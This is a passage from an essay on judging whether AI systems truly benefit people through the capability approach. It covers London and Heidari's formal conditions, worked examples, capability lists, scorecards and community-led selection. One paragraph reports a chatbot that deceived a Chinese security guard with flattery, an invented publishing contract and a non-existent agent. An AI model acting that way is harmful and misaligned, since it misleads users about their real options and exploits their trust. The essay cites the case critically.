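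Leaving benefit out would not make the assessment neutral either. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that risk depends on human choices about what to name, measure and address. A form that counts a leaked letter as a harm but has no line for a missed housing deadline already reflects a judgment about what matters in Rosa's life.

### Benefits as excuses, and benefits on paper

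A benefit test could make it easier to excuse violations of rights. The housing office might announce that 9,000 tenants got their money sooner and claim that this outweighs 40 discriminatory refusals. Utilitarian reasoning permits offsetting harm to some people with benefits to others. London and Heidari reject this, and hold that each person has a claim to function above a minimum in each sphere of life. An assessment can guard against such trade-offs by checking rights separately and letting no benefit, however large, make up for a violation.

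There is already a danger that offices will use a claimed benefit to excuse limiting people's rights. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, accepts that AI can bring real human rights benefits but finds that the government has focused on economic growth. EU law also allows an office to cite a public benefit when it limits a right. If the office had to prove the benefit, the excuse would be harder to use. Requiring it only to report the benefit gives no such protection and may even supply the excuse. Requiring a set level of benefit creates a different temptation, because an office about to miss its two-week deadline could meet it by cutting human review.

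Developers and deployers also have a reason to exaggerate benefits. Even when no one intends to mislead, a reporting requirement may produce little useful information, as with the Canadian department that used the same two sentences for six answers. Grigera cites a 2026 International Labour Organization review that found reliable productivity gains mostly in controlled experiments on well-defined tasks, and no detectable gain yet for whole economies. A vendor could quote such an experiment accurately and still mislead a city about what will happen in the city's offices.

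Requiring evidence of some benefit would help, provided that someone other than the vendor collects it after launch. Collecting it costs money, which a small charity will find harder to pay than a large company. Fixed targets also encourage vendors to exaggerate the benefit by choosing which users to recruit or count. If 95 per cent of users must succeed, the quickest way to reach that level is to recruit users who need little help, and a vendor that excludes dialect speakers from the count will look better than one that serves them. The target therefore has to cover everyone the system is meant to serve, including those who gave up.

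### If people want it, isn't that enough?

Economists may argue that an assessment need not require benefit, since a firm whose product is useless will lose its customers. This is a good argument for cheap, optional and low-risk products. Allen's group accept that consumers' wishes may justify technologies with only minimal risks, but not those with high risks. A regulator could leave optional, low-risk products alone, or at most ask for a short statement of benefits.

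Demand is much weaker evidence of benefit when the buyer isn't the person affected. The housing office chooses the screening system, and a tenant who dislikes it can't take her application to a competitor. Even people who choose for themselves may have to accept a company's terms or lose access to a platform where much of their life takes place.

When the buyer is a public body, however, the government can demand benefit as a customer. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) advises governments to test AI and use their buying power to expand what works in services such as health care and education. It also advises them, as regulators, to start from voluntary industry standards and use existing laws against harms. A city that followed this advice could write a positive target into its contract with the vendor and withhold payment if the system missed it. This avoids much of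 the argument about state power over private products, but it would not cover a bank that uses AI to refuse loans, where the applicant has little more influence over the system than a tenant has.

There is a strong case for requiring evidence of benefit from systems that people cannot refuse, and the amount of evidence should depend on the risk. Requiring a set level of benefit is reasonable where the law or the organisation's role already entitles people to something definite.

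### What the benefit should consist of

The case for requiring benefit doesn't depend on Sen. A regulator could accept all of it and still define benefit in another way. The housing office would then have to show different things:

| Content of the target | What the office would have to show |
|---|---|
| Subjective well-being | Tenants feel less stressed or more satisfied with their lives |
| Cost-benefit analysis | The gains, valued in money, exceed the costs |
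| Human rights | The system respects tenants' rights and helps them get what the law guarantees |
| Capabilities | More tenants are really able to get support and keep a secure home |

Subjective well-being, which is part of the IEEE 7010 standard, lets people judge their own lives, so it is the measure least open to the charge that officials are defining the good life. But adaptive preferences distort the answers, and a system can please people while narrowing their options. Allen and colleagues mention products that offer convenience and distraction but take away a meaningful choice about whether to take part. Satisfaction is a useful warning sign, particularly when it falls, but a rise is weak evidence of what tenants can do.

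Cost-benefit analysis addresses whether the money would do more good elsewhere, which a capability target can miss. It usually measures value by what people would pay, which favours those with more money. Suppose the city can afford only one improvement to its phone assistant. A thousand well-off residents would each pay €20 a year for a clearer display, and 4,000 poor residents would each pay €2 for dialect recognition. The display is chosen because its total is €20,000 against €8,000, although the dialect speakers cannot use the assistant at all without dialect recognition. Analysts can give more weight to poor people's money, but then they have to choose the weights, a problem Sen left open. London and Heidari's deeper objection is that a single scale treats every part of a person's life as open to trade.

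Unlike the other standards, human rights come with laws, courts and a way for people to complain. They also cover fair treatment, which capabilities leave out. Allen's criticism that rights frameworks concentrate on negative liberties is fair for much current practice, though human rights law also includes rights to education, social security and housing. Rights are less useful as a target above the legal minimum. Rosa probably has no legal right to deal with her letters without her sister's help, so a rights assessor could find nothing missing before she had the assistant and no gain afterwards, while a capability assessor would record the new option.

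It makes sense to keep human rights as limits and use capabilities to set the target, with a cost comparison to check whether a human adviser or a simpler tool would do as well. But capabilities are harder to measure. Tenants can report their stress and accountants can add up costs, but the office's files have no record of an option that nobody has taken up yet.

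## Writing the target as conditions that can be tested

Before collecting evidence about people's options, an assessor has to decide which changes to those options would count as success and which as failure. London and Heidari built a mathematical model that helps with this. It compares a person's options before and after an AI system is introduced, sets two conditions that every permissible system must meet, and defines three kinds of benefit.

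### From resources to a set of options

Take an imaginary woman of 84, Edith, who lives alone. Her resources, x, include her flat, her pension, a neighbour who looks in every morning, and any AI system she can afford. Her personal characteristics, c, include her balance, her eyesight and her skill with a phone. The social conditions around her, s, include bus routes and local customs. A pattern of use, f, is what she does with all this. The result is b, a list of the functionings she achieves:

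b = f(x; s, c)

Most of this notation comes from Sen. London and Heidari added s to separate social and environmental conversion factors from the personal ones in c.

When Edith makes a choice, she can pick f, and she can exchange some resources for others, for example by selling the flat to pay for a care home. She can't pick c or s, although both may change over the years. If X is every bundle of resources within her reach and F is every pattern of use open to her, then her freedom, Q, is everything she could achieve by combining them:

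Q = { f(x; s, c) for every x in X and every f in F }

Q stands for the capability set. London and Heidari use "interaction" for anything an AI system or another person does that changes X, c or s. A system can therefore affect Edith even if she doesn't use it. For example, her daughter might install sensors in the flat. Similarly, an employer's software might reject a job applicant who has never heard of the software.

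The formula also helps identify alternatives to an AI system. To help Rosa with her letters, a city could give her an assistant (a change in x), teach her to read (c) or make the housing office deal with tenants by telephone (s). London and Heidari think the choice among such remedies is always an ethical question, but a vendor of assistants is unlikely to raise it.

### Options above the thresholds and options that nothing beats

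Q includes terrible options, since Edith is free to sleep in a park. London and Heidari narrow it in two ways.

One way is to set a threshold, θ, for each basic capability. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's ten capabilities as their example, but an assessor would have to defend the choice of which ones get thresholds. A function r rates each option on each basic capability, and Q* contains the options that reach every threshold:

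Q* = { b in Q with r(b) ≥ θ }

Here ≥ means "at least as high on every item". A single option has to reach all the thresholds. If Edith could be safe only in a care home and could see her friends only by staying in her flat, she could reach each threshold separately, but her Q* would still be empty. The thresholds don't vary with a person's income or country, but London and Heidari lower them for someone whose disability is so profound that the usual level is impossible. A careless agency could misuse this exception to pass its own test.

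The other way uses the person's own goals. A function v rates each option on each goal in her life plan, meaning the goals and values that make up her considered idea of a good life. *Sen on well-being* (2011) describes how Sen converted a list of functionings into a single number. London and Heidari, who object to a single scale, keep a separate rating for each goal. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, which they write as v(b′) > v(b). The set M contains every option that no other available option beats:

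M = { b in Q for which no b′ in Q has v(b′) > v(b) }

M often has several members, and the model doesn't rank them. Edith does that when she chooses.

London and Heidari distinguish v from u, which stands for passing wants. A drunk person may badly want to send a message that she would never send on reflection. An assessor will find this distinction hard to apply, because someone answering a questionnaire after a tiring day may well report u rather than v.

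### Two conditions for a permissible system

A prime marks a set after the AI system arrives, so Q′ is the new version of Q.

- Condition 1: if the person had at least one option above all the thresholds, she must still have one. In symbols, if Q* ≠ ∅, then Q*′ ≠ ∅.
- Condition 2: for each option that nothing beat before, she must now have one at least as good on every goal. In symbols, for every b in M there is a b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b).

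A system may therefore remove options, as long as it leaves the person an equal or better substitute for each of her best ones. Both conditions are necessary, but meeting them does not prove that a system is permissible.

Suppose Edith cares about safety and privacy and rates each option on both, in that order. Living alone with her neighbour's help gets (2, 3), and a care home gets (3, 1). Neither beats the other, so both are in M. Her daughter then proposes a monitoring system that detects falls and reports Edith's movements. Living with the system gets (4, 1).

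| Option | Safety, privacy | Before | System arrives, neighbour stops coming | System arrives, neighbour keeps coming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with the neighbour's help | 2, 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Care home | 3, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alone, with monitoring | 4, 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first version of the story, the neighbour sees the sensors and decides that Edith no longer needs him. Monitoring is better than the care home, which is still available. But both remaining options have a privacy rating of 1, so neither is as good as (2, 3) on every goal, and Condition 2 fails. The daughter could truthfully report that the system works, that the highest safety rating available to Edith has risen from 3 to 4, and that Edith still has two options.

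If the neighbour keeps coming, Edith loses nothing and monitoring is better than the care home, so condition 2 holds and the system is a benefit. The equipment is identical in both versions, so no test of AI performance could distinguish them. The assessor would have to find out whether the neighbour kept coming.

Whether Condition 1 holds depends on the thresholds. For simplicity, suppose the same ratings measure Edith's basic capabilities, with a minimum of 2 for safety and 1 for privacy. Every option in the table meets both minimums, so Condition 1 holds whether or not the neighbour keeps coming. If the minimum for privacy were 2, only life with the neighbour's help would meet both, and Q* would be empty once he stopped. The assessor's finding would then be much graver, because London and Heidari consider an empty Q* a serious moral wrong and note that Nussbaum classes it as a violation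 of a human right.

Suppose the minimum for safety is 3 and the minimum for privacy is still 1. Before the system arrives, only the care home is in Q*, although life at home remains one of Edith's best options. London and Heidari consider the model's ability to represent this kind of conflict a strength. Someone who could take time off may prefer to work long hours because she loves her job, and respect for her life plan is a reason not to stop her. Likewise, the threshold alone would not entitle a care agency to move Edith out of her flat; the agency would also have to justify the paternalism.

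### Three kinds of benefit

All three definitions require that, for each old option in the relevant set, there is a new one at least as good, and that at least one new option is better than an old one. They differ in which options they compare and how they rate them.

| Kind of benefit | Old options | New options | Rated by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak benefit | Q | Q′ | Any wants, u | A smart speaker plays music without a phone |
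| Benefit through real freedom | Q* | Q*′ | Access to basic capabilities, r | Software plans routes for aid after an earthquake |
| Benefit through life plans | M | Q′ | The person's own goals, v | A shopkeeper uses generative AI to build a website she couldn't afford |

In symbols, a system brings a weak benefit if for every b in Q there is a b′ in Q′ with u(b′) ≥ u(b), and for some b in Q and some b′ in Q′, u(b′) > u(b). Substituting the sets and ratings in the table gives the other two formulas. For real freedom, London and Heidari leave the ordering partly open, but it must at least reflect a person's rise above a threshold.

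London and Heidari call only the second and third kinds of benefit meaningful. Almost any product brings a weak benefit to some willing buyer. In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, London asked, "How many people bought an Alexa and don't use it anymore?" A regulator who required "some benefit" and accepted the weak kind would reject very few products. For a person already above every threshold, London and Heidari would generally judge further gains by her life plan.

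A system can bring a meaningful benefit and still be impermissible. Suppose the thresholds cover only safety, with a minimum of 2, and the neighbour stops coming. Edith's safety ratings rise from 2 and 3 to 3 and 4, which satisfies the definition of benefit through real freedom. But the system still fails condition 2, because she has lost an option that was among the best by her own goals. An assessor should therefore check the two conditions before recording any benefit.

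Anyone who copied the formulas from the 2023 preprint into a contract would run into three faults:

- A system that changes nothing can bring a weak benefit. If Edith can already watch a good film or a dull one, then an option in the "new" set is better than one in the old set.
- The formula for real freedom can't be satisfied by someone who had no option above the thresholds, because it requires an old member of Q* to improve on. Yet London and Heidari say that the most significant benefits are those that lift a person over a threshold.
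- The formula for life plans ignores a new option that doesn't beat an old best one. If the monitoring system sent video to the daughter, it might get (4, 0). With the neighbour still coming, Edith would have gained a way of living and lost none. London and Heidari's explanation in words suggests that this is assistance, but under the formula it is not, because (4, 0) is worse than the care home on privacy.

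The second part could instead require the new set to contain an option that no old option equals or beats, which would fix all three problems. A useless system would then fail, and both a person lifted over the thresholds and Edith with the video system would count as better off. But a remote cabin rated (0, 4) would also count as a benefit, simply because it offers more privacy than anything Edith had before. An assessor could exclude the cabin by counting only new options above the thresholds, though a minimum of 1 for privacy would then exclude the video system as well.

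### Assistance and its failures

London and Heidari contrast assistance with five wrongs: unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. Assistance means supporting an option because it matters to the person's own idea of a good life, whereas each of the five wrongs puts somebody else's judgement or interests first.

Paternalism can be justified. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, a woman deep in conversation steps onto the wrong underground train, and her friend drags her off. The friend acts rightly if four things are true:

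1. The friend knows what she would choose on reflection.
2. She is unaware of a fact that would change her choice.
3. There is no chance to tell her.
4. The means impose no greater burden than the mistake would.

If any of these conditions is false, the paternalism is unjustified. Edith's daughter fails the first condition if she installs the monitor because she values safety over privacy, when Edith values privacy more.

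*Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open when an AI system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing. London and Heidari's four tests would rarely permit such resistance. Software usually has imperfect information about a person's considered goals, and if it can show her a message, it can usually show her the fact she is missing. One exception is a car that brakes for a distracted driver. Another is software that a person installs in advance to restrain herself, such as a filter an older adult sets up to disconnect scam calls.

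Coercion means restricting someone's choice by force or by a threat to make her worse off, without any right to do so. If most vacancies appear on one online platform, its owner could coerce job seekers by demanding sensitive personal data in return for access. Deception means controlling what a person knows or believes about her options. Exploitation means steering her towards an option for someone else's material gain. Domination, the broadest of the five, covers any case in which another party has enough power over a person's information or circumstances to get the choice it wants, whatever her own goals.

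An assessor can't identify these wrongs from the sets of options alone. Q′ is the same whether the neighbour misunderstood what the sensors were for or the daughter asked him to stay away so that her mother would accept them. Exploitation can even add an option that a person accepts freely and with full information, which satisfies Condition 2. London and Heidari can still object to an unfair bargain of this kind, but only by counting fair treatment as part of affiliation, one of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, so that unfairness violates Condition 1. One threshold would then have to cover a great deal, so it would be safer for the assessor to record separately who chose the system, who profits from it, and what they told Edith.

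### People already below a threshold

Condition 1 sets a low bar, since a system could remove nine of a person's ten options above the thresholds and still satisfy it. London and Heidari chose this deliberately because Q* represents a social minimum and people may reasonably give up some options in return for something else. Condition 2 prohibits many of the other losses, but it protects only the options that no other option beat.

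The larger gap is that Condition 1 doesn't apply to people who have no option above the thresholds, because their Q* is already empty. London and Heidari add in a footnote that an AI system must not reduce these people's access to basic capabilities any further. A city planning a system for homeless people should make this requirement a separate condition in the target, since it may apply to nearly everyone the system serves.

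### Changes that are neither better nor worse

Suppose Edith's only option is (2, 3), and a new service replaces it with (4, 2). She gains safety but loses privacy, so neither option is better on both, and Condition 2 fails. It would also fail if the service replaced (4, 2) with (2, 3). Condition 2 therefore favors whichever option Edith had first, even if she would happily have swapped it for the other.

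Adding goals makes options harder to rank. If ratings on different goals were independent and never tied, one of two options would be better on every goal half the time with two goals, but only once in 512 times with ten. Real ratings are not independent, since good health helps with most goals, but a long list will still leave many options that an assessor can't rank.

Micah Carroll and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with a test for AI systems that may change what people want. According to *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a system's behaviour passes the test only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences in the model. Inaction always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect the test would often recommend it in practice. Condition 2 is less restrictive, because a system that only adds options always satisfies it.

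A single score would avoid these stalemates. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) values a person's capabilities by the best state she can reach with them, which is one of several ways to rank sets of options. Applying this to Edith requires a weight for each goal. With equal weights, her best option is worth 5 both before the system arrives and after the neighbour stops coming. Its value rises from 7 to 9 if safety counts double, and falls from 8 to 6 if privacy does. The score always produces a verdict, but here the verdict depends entirely on the weights. Condition 2 doesn't use weights, so it fails in all three cases.

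If Edith herself says she would accept less privacy for more safety, the assessor should record this and take it into account. Otherwise the assessor would be using her goals to block a change she wants.

### Goals that change

London and Heidari treat v as fixed and leave changing goals to later work. But after a year of monitoring, Edith might stop caring about privacy. Losing the neighbour's visits would not set back her new goals, so Condition 2 would hold, though it would fail if judged by her old goals. She may have learnt that she had worried too much about privacy, or formed an adaptive preference because she could no longer have the life she wanted.

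Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research showing that preferences shift with age and circumstances, and that people's own choices and tools reshape them. They would assess all of a person's dealings with an AI system together, partly by whether she endorses them at the end. The system may have shaped that final judgement too, so they also want limits on how far it may shift her preferences and beliefs. An assistant that fits its user's values closely may need these limits most. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) assumes in its modelling that people are more likely to trust such an assistant, which gives it more influence over what they value.

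Holding Edith to her old goals would also be wrong, because people are entitled to change their minds. The assessor could record her goals before installation, ask about them again later and report the result against both sets of goals. If the results differ, somebody should ask her why.

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that accounts such as London and Heidari's presuppose a settled life plan for an AI system to advance, which some people don't yet have. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract, and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. He later took more than 500 printed pages of the conversation to the company's office in Hangzhou.

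London and Heidari's definition of deception covers the false contract, because the chatbot misled him about his options. Ji is concerned that the chatbot also made the future it described seem desirable and within reach. This can happen without any false statement. For example, a student might choose computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree leads to. Ji would therefore assess whether a system protects people's ability to form, question and revise their goals.

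London and Heidari have a partial answer. Their thresholds are meant to secure people's freedom to form, pursue and revise a life plan, and Nussbaum's list includes practical reason. But the chatbot would violate Condition 1 only if it left the guard with no option above the minimum. An assessor who shares Ji's concern would have to ask separately how people came to want what the system offers.

### One person at one moment

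The neighbour may still be coming when the assessor visits, but stop the following winter. Condition 2 would then hold at launch and fail a few months later, although nobody had changed the software. London and Heidari model only the options a person has when she interacts with the system. They admit that choosing the period to examine is an ethical decision, but they don't say how to make it.

A successful system can also become riskier over time. London and Heidari point out that once people rely on an AI system for something critical to their freedom or well-being, its faults can do them much more harm. If the system missed a fall, it would matter less while the neighbour still looked in every morning. The assessor should rate the risks again once people depend on the system.

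The conditions concern Edith's options, so they apply before she chooses one. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, recommend looking at both the options a person had and the one they chose. If Edith supposedly could have stayed at home but moved into the care home within a month, the assessor should check whether staying was really possible.

The model also covers only one person at a time. The daughter may sleep better and the neighbour may be glad to have his mornings free, but neither changes Edith's options. For products with many users, London and Heidari suggest working with the common or average life plan of the target group, and they warn that a product can help many people without helping those who need it most. Working with averages can also hide failures. Suppose 100 residents get the monitoring system and lose their neighbours' visits, and 70 of them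 care only about safety while 30 share Edith's goals. The typical resident is better off, but Condition 2 fails for 30 people. The assessor should apply the conditions to each resident, or to each group with similar goals, and report how many fail.

### From the model to a written target

London and Heidari do not intend their model to be turned into software that checks compliance automatically, and they expect that an attempt would face serious ethical and technical problems. They wrote the model to give ethicists and AI developers a common vocabulary, and planned to use it in teaching materials and workshops. Basu and López-Calva suspected that nobody could fully formalise the idea of capability, though they still found it useful.

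A person can apply the conditions without automating them. For the monitoring system, a city could write the following target, which includes the repaired definition of benefit:

1. Before installation, each resident describes the ways of living open to her and rates them on the goals she considers important.
2. Six months later, she still has each option that nothing beat, or another that she rates at least as high on every goal. If she doesn't, the city records whether she accepted the exchange freely and with full information.
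3. She has at least one new option that reaches the thresholds and that none of her old options equals or beats.
4. No resident has lost her last option above the thresholds, and those who had none have not lost any further access to basic capabilities.
5. If a resident's goals have changed, the city reports the results under both her old and her new goals.

The second, third and fourth items can each turn out to be false, unlike a promise to "improve independent living". If the second item is false for Edith, the city might fix that by asking her neighbour to start visiting again.

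## Choosing which capabilities to assess, and who chooses

The city's target for Edith's monitoring system mentions thresholds, but somebody still has to decide which capabilities get one. That choice can settle the verdict before anyone collects evidence. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, imagined an official at the US Department of Homeland Security who has to choose between two facial recognition systems for a secure building. Their illustrative figures were:

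| Capability | Metric | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full life | Quality-adjusted life years saved | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Bodily integrity | Reported sense of safety | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Affiliation | Discomfort over privacy violations, out of 10 | 7 | 3 |

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a rating of the person's health from 0 to 1, so ten years at 0.8 count as 8 QALYs. Jenkins and Nericcio concluded that Product A's small gain in QALYs comes with a much greater loss of privacy. If the official had left affiliation off the list, Product A would have won on every row, and readers could not have told from the results that anything was missing.

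### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

An assessor can avoid convenient omissions by starting from a list that somebody else wrote. Nussbaum's is the best known:

1. Life: living a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: including enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from assault, and making one's own choices about sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: including education and free expression.
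5. Emotions: forming attachments without constant fear.
6. Practical reason: working out what a good life is and planning one's own.
7. Affiliation: living with others and being treated with dignity.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying leisure.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property and working on equal terms with others.

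In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) starts from the idea of human dignity and lists ten capabilities that she thinks a life worthy of it requires. She finds Sen's "perspective of freedom" too vague to guide anyone, because some freedoms are trivial, some are bad, and some limit others. A landlord's freedom to evict at will, for example, limits a tenant's freedom to settle. Because people's preferences adapt to their circumstances, she also thinks that some claims must hold whatever people currently want. But she describes the list as revisable and expects each society to define its entries in more detail.

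The list helps assessors notice what they would otherwise overlook. A housing office that screens applications for rent support might consider only shelter. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) connected automated decisions with two less obvious entries. Someone who never learns why a bank refused her a loan will find it hard to plan her next application, which affects practical reason. If she can't contest the refusal, she also has less control over her environment. Both points apply to a tenant whom the screening system turns down.

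As it stands, though, the list is too abstract to measure. For the capability of "practical reason", Jenkins and Nericcio suggest metrics such as press freedom, freedom of worship and a United Nations index that includes women's share of seats in parliament. A housing office's new software will not change any of these. An entry is too abstract if nobody can describe what they would expect to see if that capability got worse. By this test, "practical reason" is too abstract, but "a refused tenant can find out why in time to appeal" is specific enough.

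### Sen's refusal and Robeyns's criteria

Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, explains why he does not give a "fixed and final" list. People assess capabilities for different purposes, such as measuring poverty or judging whether a state respects human rights, and their understanding of what matters improves over time. He therefore wants public discussion to select and weigh the capabilities in each context. *The helicopter view* (2014), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, warns that a method that is right for selecting capabilities in a theory of justice may be wrong for other uses. The assessor of a phone assistant has a much smaller question to answer than Nussbaum, who was writing about the principles behind constitutions.

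Sen's position also carries a risk when a company assesses its own product. Public reasoning requires a public with the time, information and standing to take part. Without one, the company can say that the choice depends on the context and pick whichever capabilities its product improves.

In 2003 the philosopher and economist Ingrid Robeyns proposed five criteria that make this harder to do unnoticed. Whoever draws up a list should write it out and defend it, explain the method that produced it, and write it at a level of abstraction that suits its purpose. Empirical or policy work should have two lists, an ideal one made without regard to the available data and a practical one that leaves out what nobody can currently measure or achieve. The list should include every important capability and none that repeats another. When Robeyns applied the criteria to gender inequality in Western countries,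 her list included care work at home and control over one's own time, neither of which has its own heading in Nussbaum's list.

The lecturer's notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* call the difference between Robeyns's and Nussbaum's approaches largely academic, since both propose a list to highly educated audiences, get feedback and amend it. That description is fair, and Robeyns's criteria alone won't ensure that tenants help choose the list. But the criteria do give tenants something to check. If the ideal list includes "can speak to a caseworker" and the practical list doesn't, a tenants' association can ask why.

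### From a profession's goals to a scorecard

Jenkins and Nericcio wanted non-experts to be able to apply their Human Impact Scorecard to an AI system within a few hours. The assessor identifies the goals of the domain (such as medicine or journalism) where the system will operate, selects the capabilities closest to those goals, and then finds established metrics for each one. They start from a list of twelve capabilities adapted from Nussbaum's, including a healthy natural environment, which they added.

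The assessor finds a domain's goals by talking to its practitioners and reading what their professional bodies publish. Jenkins and Nericcio suggest asking what people in the field hope to contribute to society, what they praise themselves for, and what benefits users and the public expect from them. The answer should be one that most reasonable practitioners could accept, even if they don't all agree on it.

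In their main medical example, a hospital procurement officer is choosing between two AI systems that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from retinal scans. One may miss more cases, while the other may raise more false alarms. The officer takes the goal of medicine to be a long life in good health and selects two capabilities, a full life and bodily health. A full life is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and bodily health by treatment success. The scorecard also has a row for staff hours, which are an expense rather than a capability.

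In the completed scorecard, each missed case loses 2 QALYs, lowers treatment success by 12 per cent and takes up 6 staff hours. Each false alarm only takes up 3 staff hours. These figures are illustrative and are the same for both vendors, so the officer still needs each product's error rates to choose between them. Suppose that, for every 1,000 patients, system A misses 10 cases and raises 100 false alarms, while system B misses 20 and raises 40. System A's errors then lose 20 QALYs and take up 360 staff hours, while system B's lose 40 QALYs and take up 240 hours. Choosing A would save 20 QALYs but require 120 more staff hours, a comparison that is much more useful to a hospital than two accuracy percentages.

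But the example began with capabilities and ended by measuring health outcomes and working time. Retinopathy can take away a person's sight, and with it her ability to drive, read or keep her job, yet the scorecard has no separate entry for any of these. It also doesn't cover whether she can get to the clinic for treatment after a correct diagnosis. Jenkins and Nericcio mention over-treatment as a danger of false alarms when they introduce the case, but they then record only the staff time false alarms take up, and leave out the week a patient may spend believing she could go blind.

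Some of these gaps arise because practitioners supply the goals and none of the method's three steps requires the officer to ask a patient. The same problem has worse results in an example about software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, for use in parole decisions. Jenkins and Nericcio select a full life and control over material conditions, and measure them by life expectancy, homelessness and employment. They leave out freedom of movement, although their own list includes it under bodily integrity and a parole board decides whether a prisoner gets it back.

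Jenkins and Nericcio recognise the pull towards convenient data, which they call measurability bias. They cite research in which people in severe poverty spoke mainly of powerlessness, shame and humiliation, and less of physical pain. They recommend several metrics for each capability, though the retinopathy scorecard has only one for each. They merge bodily health with bodily integrity because, they say, the metrics for the two are very similar in practice. The metrics they suggest for the merged capability include body weight, access to food, the price of medicine and hospital deaths, and an assault would rarely show up in any of these.

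Established metrics have advantages because other researchers have tested them and a hospital can compare its results with those of other hospitals. But a list on which every capability matches data the organisation already holds is a warning sign. If the assessor can't name one capability that was left out for lack of data, the available data probably determined the list. Robeyns's ideal list is a good remedy if the assessor writes it before looking at the data.

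### Letting affected people choose

Computer scientists often describe projects in health care or conservation as "AI for social good" without saying who decides what is good. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) proposed that the people a project affects should decide. In their framework, PACT, community members choose the capabilities at the start and later judge whether the system has improved those capabilities. Bondi and her co-authors preferred this to Nussbaum's list because they think a project can be for social good only if it responds to the values of the community it affects.

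They provide questions for researchers to return to throughout a project, and worded them so that nobody can answer with a simple yes or no, since a checklist could become a cheap seal of approval. The questions about selection include:

- What do the various groups wish they could do or be as a result of the project?
- What are the priorities of the most vulnerable people?
- Would any of the chosen capabilities help to secure others?
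- How closely do the project's values match the community's, as opposed to the designers'?

The third question could change a city's plans for Rosa. Bondi and colleagues give reading as an example of a capability that can secure others, such as work, friendships and control over one's surroundings. Residents discussing this question might therefore ask for reading classes as well as the phone assistant. The fourth question can end a project, for example if a community accepts elephant hunting and the researchers want to build software against poachers. It is better for everyone to discover such a conflict before the work begins.

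Bondi and colleagues reject a simple vote. A majority might support a polluting factory beside a river, while the people living at the site would bear the damage. The same could happen with rent support. If the office pays 900 applicants and refuses 100, a vote on priorities would probably put speed far above explanations, because most voters have never needed an explanation. Bondi and colleagues recommend moderated discussion that looks for decisions everyone can reasonably accept. They also want researchers to pay or otherwise compensate participants, and to let community representatives stop the project.

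Choosing capabilities in workshops takes much more time than using a scorecard, and the results depend on who attends. Bondi and colleagues describe two workshops in Mumbai on AI and tuberculosis, where participants quickly identified needs that AI researchers alone would have missed. They list experts, non-profits, health officials, people from industry and researchers as participants. They don't list patients, although a non-profit may have spoken for some of them.

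A housing office that consults only the users of its screening system could leave out every tenant, because the users are the caseworkers. Inviting the tenants who receive support would still miss people whom the system refused and those who gave up halfway through the form. If everyone consulted has a login or receives a payment, the office may have missed these groups. It could check by comparing the list of people consulted with its own list of affected people and looking for groups with nobody present.

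Lundgard describes a more extreme case, in which Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues tried to make text prediction more accurate for speakers of African-American English. They tested the results with anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, whom they asked to act as speakers of either African-American or standard American English. They collected no demographic information. Lundgard points out that the test can't show what real speakers want. Some might welcome the predictions, while others might find it insulting for a phone to imitate the way they talk.

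Even when an assessor consults the right people, they may ask for too little. Rosa gave up on reading decades ago, so if the city asks what she would like, she may suggest a clearer voice on the assistant and never mention classes. Adaptive preferences are a likely explanation when the people with the fewest options make the smallest requests, or when everyone asks only for minor repairs to existing services. An assessor could first let residents speak freely and then go through Nussbaum's ten headings with them, asking whether anything is missing. Inviting someone who learned to read at fifty may also help. If Rosa then says she has thought about it and would rather spend her evenings with her sister, the assessor should accept her answer.

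Bondi and colleagues don't endorse a specific method for measuring the capabilities a community chooses. They are confident that suitable methods exist, but a community that follows their framework could choose its capabilities well and still be unable to tell whether the project has worked.

### Starting from the product's design

Ratti and Graves have an auditor choose the capability by translating the benefit a developer advertises for its product into one of Nussbaum's central capabilities. For a medical tool this will usually be health, but the auditor still has to decide what "health" means. Ratti and Graves thought Nussbaum's definition of bodily health was too focused on results, so they turned to the health researcher Jennifer Prah Ruger. She separates health outcomes from health agency, which is people's ability to pursue the health goals they value.

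The difference matters for the imaginary company that delivers meals to people with diabetes. If the capability is good blood sugar, the company could choose every dish. If it includes health agency, patients need some say over what they eat. Ratti and Graves expect the meals to be ineffective without that say, because adults generally make their own choices about food. The measure of success can also exclude people. Judging the programme by patients' own glucose tests assumes they have a knowledge of their health that few people have, according to Ratti and Graves.

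Their audit then has four steps:

1. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool.
2. Software searches this account for passages that involve conversion factors, using terms that the auditor has chosen.
3. Ethicists or social scientists inside the company compare those passages with research on what patients need in order to benefit.
4. The auditors and developers hold a workshop on how to improve the design.

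Such an audit could find problems that a scorecard or public meeting would miss. Developers often leave out scanned medical records because the text is full of gaps and errors. If those records come mainly from underserved areas, the tool will learn little about the patients there. A missing test result is also ambiguous, since the patient may have had no transport to the clinic or may have been monitoring herself carefully at home.

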